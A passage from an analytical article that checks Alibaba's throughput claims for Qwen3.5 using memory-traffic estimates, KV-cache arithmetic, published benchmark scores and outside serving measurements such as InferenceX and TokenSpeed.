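Alibaba's four speedup figures for Qwen3.5 are consistent with a company chart, reproduced by The Decoder, that puts Qwen3-235B-A22B at 2.5 times the throughput of Qwen3-Max at 32K and 2.6 times at 256K. Dividing Qwen3.5's speedup over Qwen3-Max by its speedup over Qwen3-235B-A22B gives 2.46 at 32K (8.6/3.5) and 2.64 at 256K (19.0/7.2). This makes a misprint unlikely, but it isn't an independent check, because all the figures come from Alibaba.

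The chart also shows how much the headline gain depends on the baseline. At 256K, Qwen3-235B-A22B decoded 2.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max, despite using full attention in every layer. The 7.2-fold gain over Qwen3-235B-A22B is therefore a better indication of the new architecture's effect than the 19-fold gain over Qwen3-Max.

### What the post leaves out

The post gives no absolute speed in tokens per second. It also omits the type and number of chips, the serving software, the numerical precision, the batch size and whether Qwen3.5 used speculative decoding. These choices can change the result a lot. Alibaba Cloud warned in its earlier post on Qwen3-Next that the improvement in throughput "depends highly on the implementation".

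It is also unclear how many chips Alibaba used. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-Max needs more than 2 TB for its weights alone. Eight H200 chips have about 1.13 TB of memory, so with H200s Alibaba would have needed more than eight chips or fewer bytes per parameter. If it used more chips for one model than for another, the throughput ratio depends on whether it divided each model's throughput by the number of chips.

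Qwen3-Max is also a closed model. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* describes it as a mixture of experts that follows the design of the Qwen3 series, but doesn't give its active parameters, number of layers or attention heads. In the chart, Qwen3-Max lost throughput between 32K and 256K at almost the same rate as Qwen3-235B-A22B, as one would expect if both use full attention in every layer. But the size of its cache can't be calculated from public information, so only the comparison with Qwen3-235B-A22B can be checked.

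That model also has two versions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a context of 128K tokens for the original, and LM Studio's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507* lists 262,144 for the updated version. Alibaba doesn't say which one it timed. The difference should hardly affect speed, since both versions have 22 billion active parameters and choose 8 of 128 experts.

### Throughput and the speed one user sees

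A server can raise its throughput by serving more people at once, without answering any of them faster. *Folding Attention Biases into Keys Makes Compacted KV Caches Run on Standard* (2026) reports an example with Qwen3-32B, run on one A100 chip with texts of up to 6,969 tokens. Shrinking each text's KV cache to a tenth of its size raised the number of simultaneous requests from 7 to 45 and total throughput from 135 to 872 tokens per second, but each user still got about 19 tokens per second.

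The Decoder reported that Qwen3.5 "processes requests 19 times faster" than Qwen3-Max, but Alibaba's figure covers only the decode phase. A request also includes prefill, where the gain is smaller. Someone who sends a long document and wants a one-line answer will mostly notice the prefill speed. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University measured how many bits of cache each model produced per second of prefill on eight H200 chips. Dividing the size of the cache and states by this rate gives the prefill time, which implies that Qwen3.5 reads a prompt about 1.3 times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B at 32K tokens and 2.1 times as fast at 128K.

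### A simple model of one decode step

Memory traffic is enough for a rough check of Alibaba's figures. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a model in which each decode step reads the weights once and the cache of every request in the batch. Throughput is then

B × bandwidth / (W + B × C)

where B is the number of requests, W is the weights read in bytes, and C is the memory traffic for one request's cache.

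For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the cache takes

94 layers × 2 (key and value) × 4 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 192,512 bytes per token

Qwen3.5 needs 30,720 bytes per token, the same 30 KiB that Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists for it. The ratio is 6.3.

The recurrent states add a fixed amount to C in Qwen3.5. *KVBuffer* (2026) keeps them in 32-bit precision when testing smaller Qwen3.5 models. The same precision here means reading and writing about 0.38 GB of state per request at each step. The states account for 27 percent of the traffic per request at 32,768 tokens, but less than 5 percent at 262,144. With the states included, Qwen3-235B-A22B needs 4.6 times as much traffic per request as Qwen3.5 at the shorter length and 6.0 times at the longer one.

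W depends on how many experts the batch uses. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion per token, so the 120 experts it skips in each layer hold the other 213 billion. One expert per layer therefore accounts for about 1.8 billion parameters across the whole model, and everything outside the experts accounts for about 8 billion. If the router chose experts at random, the model would read about 411 GB of 16-bit weights per step for a batch of 32 requests, compared with 379 GB for Qwen3.5.

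Qwen3.5's lead grows with text length because its memory traffic grows more slowly. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) derives the text length at which cache traffic exceeds weight traffic. With 32 requests, this length is about 67,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B-A22B and about 390,000 for Qwen3.5, which is beyond Qwen3.5's native context limit. Going from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens increases total traffic per step 3.3-fold in the older model but only 1.5-fold in Qwen3.5. The lead should therefore grow by a factor of about 2.2. In Alibaba's figures, it grows by a factor of 2.1, from 3.5 to 7.2.

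*The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) measured a similar effect within a single model. With its full cache, Qwen3-4B slowed from 36.9 to 8.4 tokens per second on one H20 chip as the text grew from 8K to 256K tokens. With a fixed-size cache, it slowed only from 54.0 to 52.2. Qwen3.5's slowdown should fall between these two, because 15 of its layers still have a growing cache.

The model does less well at predicting the size of the lead. The table shows how far ahead Qwen3.5 should be if both models serve the same number of requests with 16-bit weights:

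| Requests in the batch | Lead at 32,768 tokens | Lead at 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Upper limit, when caches dominate | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Alibaba's figures | 3.5 | 7.2 |

The reported 7.2 is above the limit for any batch size. Even without counting the recurrent states, the limit would be 6.3. So either Qwen3.5 had an advantage this calculation leaves out, or the older model ran less efficiently than it could have.

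### How many long texts fit on one server

Equal batches are an unrealistic test of throughput, because a smaller cache lets a server accept more requests. The next table assumes eight H200 chips with 8-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, and fills the memory completely. Its middle row is an imaginary version of Qwen3.5 with full attention in all 60 layers, which isolates the effect of the hybrid:

| Model | Requests of 262,144 tokens that fit | Relative throughput at 32,768 tokens | Relative throughput at 262,144 tokens |
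|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 with full attention throughout | 22 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 87 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Alibaba's figure for Qwen3.5 | not given | 3.5 | 7.2 |

In this calculation, the hybrid triples throughput at both lengths, and the other differences in size and shape raise it by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is slightly above Alibaba's figure at 32K and about a third below it at 256K.

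The two real models would also give each user almost the same speed at 262,144 tokens. Both servers are full, so each reads roughly 1 TB per step. This takes at least 26 milliseconds for Qwen3-235B-A22B and 28 for Qwen3.5, which gives each user at most about 38 and 36 tokens per second. However, the Qwen3.5 server can serve 87 users at once instead of 17. Qwen3.5 would be faster for a user with the whole server to themselves, but only by a factor of about 2.3, according to the earlier table.

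The result depends on how much memory is left after loading the weights. With 16-bit weights, Qwen3.5 takes up 807 GB of the 1,128 GB, leaving room for 38 requests, compared with 9 for the full-attention version. Qwen3-235B-A22B has much smaller weights and fits 13 requests. Qwen3.5's predicted lead over it falls to a factor of 2.5 at 32K and 3.6 at 256K. The 16-bit weights don't fit on eight H100 chips, which have 80 GB each. With 8-bit weights, those chips have room for 28 requests with the hybrid and 7 with the full-attention version.

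These counts ignore working memory and extra copies, so a real server would hold fewer requests. The sample SGLang command in Qwen's model card reserves 80 percent of the memory for weights and caches and splits every layer across eight chips. With the duplicated key-value heads and 16-bit weights, eight H200s have room for only two requests of 262,144 tokens. The command is a simple way to start the model, but measuring maximum throughput would require a different layout.

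### Where the gain could come from

Qwen3.5 differs from Qwen3-235B-A22B in several ways that affect memory traffic:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Linear attention in three of every four layers | KV cache 4 times smaller, with fixed-size states added |
| 60 layers instead of 94 | KV cache 1.6 times smaller |
| 2 key-value heads of 256 numbers instead of 4 of 128 | none on the size of the cache |
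| 17 billion active parameters instead of 22 billion | about 1.3 times less weight traffic for a single request |
| 397 billion total parameters instead of 235 billion | up to 1.7 times more weight traffic in large batches |
| Multi-token prediction | several tokens per step, if Alibaba used it |

Most of the 6.3-fold reduction in cache comes from the linear-attention layers, and the rest comes from having fewer layers. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports a similar result for two designs of about 7.4 billion parameters. At 256K tokens, the design with 32 full-attention layers needs 32.0 GiB of cache, while a three-to-one Gated DeltaNet hybrid with full attention in 7 of its 28 layers needs 7.0 GiB.

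Having fewer key-value heads doesn't shrink Qwen3.5's cache, because each head is twice as wide as in Qwen3-235B-A22B. It can even be a disadvantage when a server splits every layer across eight chips. The server then stores four copies of each key-value head in Qwen3.5 but only two in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which reduces Qwen3.5's advantage in cache size from a factor of 6.3 to 3.1.

The key-value heads did matter in Alibaba's earlier comparison of Qwen3-Next with Qwen3-32B, which has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers in each of its 64 layers. By Raschka's formula, Qwen3-32B's cache takes 262,144 bytes per token, 10.7 times the 24,576 bytes for Qwen3-Next. Linear attention accounts for a factor of 4 in that difference, the heads for a factor of 2 and the number of layers for a factor of 1.3. Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3-Next had nearly 4 times the decoding throughput of Qwen3-32B at 4K tokens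 and more than 10 times beyond 32K. The gain beyond 32K is close to the reduction in cache size. The number of key-value heads in Qwen3-Max is unknown, so the heads could account for some of the 19-fold gain over that model.

The smaller number of active parameters explains little of the gain on long texts. It mainly helps when the machine handles one request at a time. In a large batch, the requests together use nearly all the experts, so the machine has to read nearly all the weights, and Qwen3.5 has more of them than the older model.

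Speculative decoding is a plausible source of the missing part. The model can check several guessed tokens while reading each request's cache only once, so throughput can increase even when cache traffic dominates. An H100 has enough spare arithmetic capacity for this, since it can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. Singh's formula gives 16 operations per byte of cache for both Qwen models, and 64 when the model checks four tokens at once. The Qwen3 models had no built-in module for multi-token prediction, which Qwen3-Next introduced to the series.

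If speculative decoding increased throughput by a factor of about 1.5, the estimated speedup for the full server at 256K would rise from 4.9 to the reported 7.2. The same factor at 32K would give 5.7, well above the reported 3.5. Speculative decoding may have helped less at 32K because the full server would handle about 600 requests at once, and in PyTorch's tests of the 397-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller with larger batches.

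Another set of assumptions fits both figures. With 24 requests per batch, 16-bit weights and enough chips to hold the caches, memory traffic gives speedups of 1.5 and 3.1 times. Multiplying both by 2.3 gives 3.5 and 7.1. In vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a deployment guide for a later Qwen model, speculative decoding with three guessed tokens makes decoding about 2.3 times as fast for each user. This match is suggestive, but it's easy to fit two results by choosing two numbers. Better software for Qwen3.5, or less time spent on communication between chips because the model has fewer layers, could also explain part of the factor of 2.3.

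Alibaba could settle the question by publishing the batch sizes and the results without speculative decoding. To measure the hybrid's contribution, it would also need to time a model of the same size with full attention in every layer. That model could use random weights, as long as the experts receive a realistic load.

### Is the performance comparable?

Alibaba Cloud compares Qwen3.5's throughput with Qwen3-Max's on the condition that "the performance is comparable". This condition appears in the post's section on pretraining, where the company also says that Qwen3.5 matches Qwen3-Max-Base, the version before post-training. But the table of base-model scores omits Qwen3-Max-Base. Qwen3.5 beats Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is in the table, on 17 of 18 tests and ties on the other. Qwen3.5 therefore has both higher throughput and better scores than that model, though it was also trained on more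 and better-filtered data.

For Qwen3-Max, the available comparison is between the finished models. Alibaba's table of language tests has 40 scores for both Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the reasoning version:

| Group of tests | Qwen3.5 higher / equal / lower | Average difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 / 0 / 1 | +1.7 |
| Following instructions | 2 / 0 / 1 | +3.0 |
| Long texts | 1 / 1 / 0 | +1.3 |
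| Science and expert questions | 1 / 1 / 1 | −0.2 |
| Competition mathematics and programming | 0 / 0 / 5 | −2.5 |
| General agent tasks | 6 / 0 / 0 | +9.0 |
| Search by agents | 3 / 1 / 1 | +7.8 |
| Languages other than English | 8 / 0 / 0 | +4.6 |
| Programming by agents | 4 / 0 / 0 | +11.1 |

Most of these results are better than "comparable". The largest gains are in agent tasks, where the model uses tools over many steps. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work on a computer's command line, Qwen3.5 scored 52.5 and the older model 22.5. A jump this large probably comes from Alibaba's much larger reinforcement-learning programme, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the attention design.

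The exception is difficult reasoning, where Qwen3.5 scored lower on all five competition tests, by 2.0 to 3.2 points. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it scored 80.9 against 83.9. Some of these gaps are tiny in practice. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year, so 2 points is less than one problem. But lower scores on all five tests suggest a small real deficit, which could come from the model's smaller size, its training or its attention design. On HLE, a set of very hard expert questions, Qwen3.5 scored 28.7 against 30.2, but the two models tied at 37.6 on a version with corrected questions.

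The long-text scores matter most for judging the hybrid. Qwen3.5 ties on AA-LCR and leads by 2.6 points on LongBench v2, or about 13 of 503 questions. These results give no sign that Alibaba gave up long-text quality for speed, though better post-training could mask a loss from the architecture.

A fair comparison of cost would also need the length of the answers, because throughput counts tokens and a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of them for one problem. If Qwen3.5 needed twice as many tokens as Qwen3-Max-Thinking to reach the same score, a 19-fold gain in token throughput would mean only about a 9.5-fold gain in problems solved per second. Qwen3.5's larger vocabulary helps, since each token tends to carry more text. Alibaba's post gives no answer lengths for either model. It also does not break down the long-text scores by length, so there is no measure of quality at 256K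 to compare with the 19-fold throughput gain at that length.

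## Serving speeds measured outside Alibaba

The weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B are public, and several groups outside Alibaba have timed the model. They can't repeat Alibaba's main comparison, which is with Qwen3-Max, because that model's weights are closed. But their measurements show how fast the released model runs in practice, and how much its speed depends on the software and the length of the text.

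### Total throughput against speed per user

The largest set of public results comes from InferenceX, a benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each result links to its settings and logs, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. The usual test for Qwen3.5 uses prompts of 8,192 tokens and a target answer length of 1,024.

SemiAnalysis repeats the test with more and more simultaneous users. Total throughput then rises, but each user's answer arrives more slowly. Plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve, and the fair way to compare chips is at the same speed per user. The table shows total tokens per second per GPU at six such speeds. The figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Running Qwen3.5 on MI355X*, *Running Qwen3.5 on B200* and *Running Qwen3.5 on B300*, with runs up to August 2026:

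| Tokens per second for each user | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7,327 | 8,501 (8-bit) | 9,053 (8-bit) |
| 50 | 6,209 | 12,503 | 15,815 |
| 75 | 5,076 | 9,928 | 12,650 |
| 100 | 4,208 | 7,924 | 10,337 |
| 150 | 2,830 | 5,679 | 7,165 |
| 200 | not reached | 4,360 | 5,286 |

All points use SGLang and, except where marked, 4-bit precision. The summaries don't give the SGLang version or say which points use speculative decoding.

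At 50 tokens per second per user, each B200 GPU processes 12,503 tokens per second, but this total includes the prompts, which are eight times as long as the answers. Only about a ninth of the total, or 1,390 tokens per second, is newly written text, enough for about 28 users. At 200 tokens per second per user, the GPU writes about 480 tokens per second, about a third as much, which is enough for two or three users.

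The dip in throughput at 30 tokens per second on the Nvidia chips is an artifact of missing data. SemiAnalysis evidently has no 4-bit run at that speed, so the table uses 8-bit results there. An operator could use the 4-bit settings from the next row and get both higher speed and higher throughput.

In these tests, numerical precision affects throughput more than the choice between some of the chips. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Google's Ironwood chip with Nvidia's B200 and B300 at 8-bit precision, without speculative decoding. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood reached 9,364 total tokens per second, the B200 8,903 and the B300 8,925. The B200's throughput at 4-bit precision and 50 tokens per second per user is 40 percent higher than at 8-bit precision and 20 tokens per second per user, though speculative decoding may account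 for part of the difference. Ibarra and colleagues warn that 4-bit precision somewhat reduces quality.

### A 19-fold gain on the same chips

Early measurements of Qwen3.5 went out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) reports that throughput at 40 tokens per second per user rose from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second per GPU between 20 February and 19 May 2026. The chips, the 8-bit precision and the 8K-token prompts stayed the same, but SGLang went from version 0.5.8 to 0.5.12 and SemiAnalysis changed the settings.

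SemiAnalysis measured this 19-fold gain by comparing Qwen3.5 with itself. It is unrelated to the 19 in Alibaba's announcement, which came from comparing Qwen3.5 with another model at 256K tokens.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the point of comparison:

| Tokens per second for each user | February | May | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,259 | 4,861 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 859 | 4,449 | 5.2 |
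| 35 | 612 | 4,114 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 192 | 3,660 | 19.0 |
| 50 | not reached | 2,959 | – |

In February, the server could deliver at most about 41 tokens per second to each user, even with only four users. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that 40 tokens per second was therefore close to the old setup's limit, where throughput collapses.

Much of the improvement came from using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model. In February, SemiAnalysis spread one copy over eight GPUs. By April, it was also testing copies on two. With four users, throughput per GPU rose 6.25-fold between those runs, because each copy used a quarter as many GPUs and its total throughput still rose 1.56-fold. The extra speed let sixteen users share the two GPUs at 38.5 tokens per second each, which is eight users per GPU, compared with half a user per GPU when four users shared eight.

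SemiAnalysis attributes most of the gain to three changes in the code for AMD chips. In the developers' tests, these raised total throughput by 30, 5 and 2 percent, or about 40 percent if the gains multiply. The tests used different numbers of users, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that the new settings contributed at least as much as the code changes. Anyone who tried two GPUs in February may have been able to get some of the gain then.

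Google reports similar progress on Ironwood. Between April and June 2026, software improvements made the model 3.1 times as fast on decode-heavy work and 4.7 times as fast on prefill-heavy work, in tests with up to 512 simultaneous requests. Splitting every layer across eight devices had duplicated the key-value heads and left room for only about 200 requests, so Google gave each device its own requests and split only the experts across devices. Reading the cache in blocks of 256 tokens instead of 16 also shortened the attention step during decoding by a third.

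### The TokenSpeed record

At the other end of the trade-off curve, a server can devote all its hardware to one user. In May 2026, PyTorch reported a record of up to 580 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with the serving program TokenSpeed. The conditions were:

- **Hardware:** eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, with every layer split across all of them
- **Precision:** NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format
- **Software:** the latest TokenSpeed image at the time, with no version number given
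- **Work:** one simulated agent session at a time, starting at 50,000 tokens and growing by 800 per turn

The post doesn't state whether multi-token prediction was on during the record run. It probably was, because it at least doubled single-user speed in the post's other tests. Alibaba's Tongyi team and Nvidia's engineers contributed to the work, so the result isn't fully independent.

The record comes to about 73 output tokens per second per GPU. At 200 tokens per second per user, the B200 in the InferenceX test generates about 480. The prompts differ, but the comparison roughly shows the tradeoff. In the record run, the user gets text almost three times as fast, but each GPU produces less than a sixth as much.

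PyTorch also reports a total of about 1,000 tokens per minute per GPU for 16 simultaneous users on eight GPUs. The unit must be wrong, because a single user at 580 tokens per second already works out to 4,350 tokens per minute per GPU. There is therefore no reliable second point for plotting TokenSpeed's own curve.

### Decoding still slows as the text grows

Three sets of runs cover several context lengths. PyTorch tested TokenSpeed on eight B200s. The other two are community runs on Apple computers: oMLX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* covers the smaller model on an M5 Max with version 0.2.23 of the oMLX software, and another oMLX page covers the 397-billion-parameter model on an M3 Ultra with version 0.2.10. All figures are tokens per second for a single user:

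| Tokens in the text | 397B on eight B200s | 397B on M3 Ultra | 35B-A3B on M5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | – | 35.3 | 137.1 |
| 8K | – | 32.2 | 123.5 |
| 16K | – | 25.6 | 112.1 |
| 32K | – | 18.5 | 98.9 |
| 64K | – | – | 70.5 |
| 128K | 530 | – | 48.5 |
| 195K | – | – | 24.8 |
| 256K | 495 | – | – |
| 1M | 445 | – | – |

On the Apple pages, peak memory at 1K tokens is 19 GB for the small model and 210 GB for the large one, which implies about 4 bits per parameter. The pages don't list the precision.

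The time per token rises with text length because the remaining full-attention layers read a KV cache that grows with the text. It should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the length, and the M5 Max results fit this well up to 128K. The time per token rises from 7.3 milliseconds at 1K to 10.1 at 32K, 14.2 at 64K and 20.6 at 128K, or about 0.1 milliseconds for every thousand tokens. At 195K it jumps to 40.3 milliseconds, too large an increase for cache reading alone, which suggests that the run hit some other limit.

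On the M3 Ultra, most of the slowdown probably comes from the software. The large model's cache is about 1 GB at 32K tokens, and the chip's memory can deliver 819 GB per second, so reading the cache should add just over 1 millisecond per token, but the time per token rose by 26 milliseconds. In vLLM's tests on a single AMD chip without speculative decoding, the same model slowed by only about 2 percent at 30,000 tokens. vLLM warns that its default attention program for that chip slows down on this model as the context grows, and recommends another.

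At 256K tokens, the full-attention layers slow decoding noticeably even with good software. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) makes these layers sparse in several trained hybrids without changing any weights. During decoding, each modified layer reads only the most recent tokens, the first 256 tokens, and a limited number of 32-token pages that best match the query. A search chooses the limits for each layer.

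They tested Ornith-1.0-397B in vLLM on Nvidia GB200 chips, with four requests at a time. Like Qwen3.5, the model has full attention in 15 of its 60 layers. Decoding became 1.16 times as fast at 64K tokens and 2.06 times as fast at 256K. Full attention must therefore have used at least 14 percent of the original decoding time at 64K and 51 percent at 256K, even if the sparse layers took no time. The gains for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were slightly larger, at 1.20 and 2.23 times.

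Average accuracy over 21 sets of long-text tasks stayed within half a point of the original. Those tasks only went up to 64K tokens, and the largest speedup comes at a longer length, where nobody has checked the quality. The method also slows decoding on short texts and doesn't shrink the cache.

TokenSpeed slows much less, by only 16 percent between 128K and one million tokens of context. Eight fast chips share the reading of a single user's cache, and speculative decoding lets each read serve several tokens. A server handling many long conversations would slow down more.

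### What tests with 8K prompts miss

Most of the public results use prompts of about 8,000 tokens, a length at which the hybrid design helps little. By the simple account of memory traffic used for Alibaba's figures, with 32 users and 8-bit weights, full attention in all 60 layers would increase the data moved per decode step by only about 6 percent at 8,192 tokens. At 262,144 tokens, each step would move about 2.7 times as much data as it does with the hybrid. An 8K test therefore mainly measures how well a server handles the experts.

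Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, argue that such tests no longer resemble real use, which increasingly consists of long sessions with coding agents. Their benchmark, also called AgentX, uses synthetic text to replay the lengths and timing of 393 recorded sessions. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives the median request as 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. For Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis leaves out requests longer than 256K tokens.

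Nvidia's lead over AMD is much larger in this test than in the 8K test. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* reports that Nvidia's chips delivered more than 20 times the performance of AMD's at 90 tokens per second per user, with both running SGLang. In the 8K test, the B200 was 1.9 times as fast as the MI355X at 100 tokens per second. If 90 is near the end of AMD's curve, the ratio of 20 may be inflated in the same way as the 19-fold gain. Still, software that handles short prompts well evidently isn't guaranteed to be fast on long ones.

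On AgentX, at 158 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis lists 46,242 tokens per second per chip for the B200 and 121,767 for the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, both in 4-bit precision. These figures are heavily inflated because nearly all the tokens are input tokens, and the server takes most of them from its cache instead of processing them again. They therefore can't be compared with the 12,503 from the 8K test.

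### Comparisons with full-attention models

None of these results shows how much speed linear attention adds, because measuring that requires a comparison with a full-attention model of similar size on the same machine. No outside group appears to have published such a comparison for the 397-billion-parameter model at 32K and 256K tokens. The closest published comparisons use smaller models.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3-32B in vLLM on one B200, with 32 requests and texts from 4K to 256K tokens. At 256K, Qwen3.5 took 579 seconds to process all the prompts and generate the first token of each answer, while Qwen3-32B took 6,429 seconds, about 11 times as long. The paper also reports that Qwen3.5's decoding speed was nearly as steady across text lengths as that of the paper's own hybrid model, while the dense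 models slowed down.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the gap doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion parameters for every token while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion. Memory limits also affect the comparison. At 262,144 tokens, one request to Qwen3-32B needs a 69 GB cache. 32 requests would need 2.2 TB, far more than one B200 has, so the server must have processed them a few at a time.

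Comparisons between models of more similar size give mixed results. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B could cache much more text than the full-attention Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B had higher prefill throughput in a test with eight requests. *dQwen3.5* (2026) timed models that process a whole text in one pass, on an Nvidia GH200. With about 1.4 billion parameters in the main network, the hybrid was slower than its full-attention counterpart on short texts and faster on long ones. That test measured work similar to prefill, not step-by-step decoding.

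*Priming* (2026) describes a cleaner method, which is to convert a trained Transformer into a hybrid and serve the two side by side, so that the models compared have nearly the same size and shape. The paper reports moderate gains in prefill and attributes the gains in long-text decoding to larger batches, which are possible because each request needs less cache. Outsiders could also check half of Alibaba's claims directly by timing Qwen3.5 against Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose weights are public.
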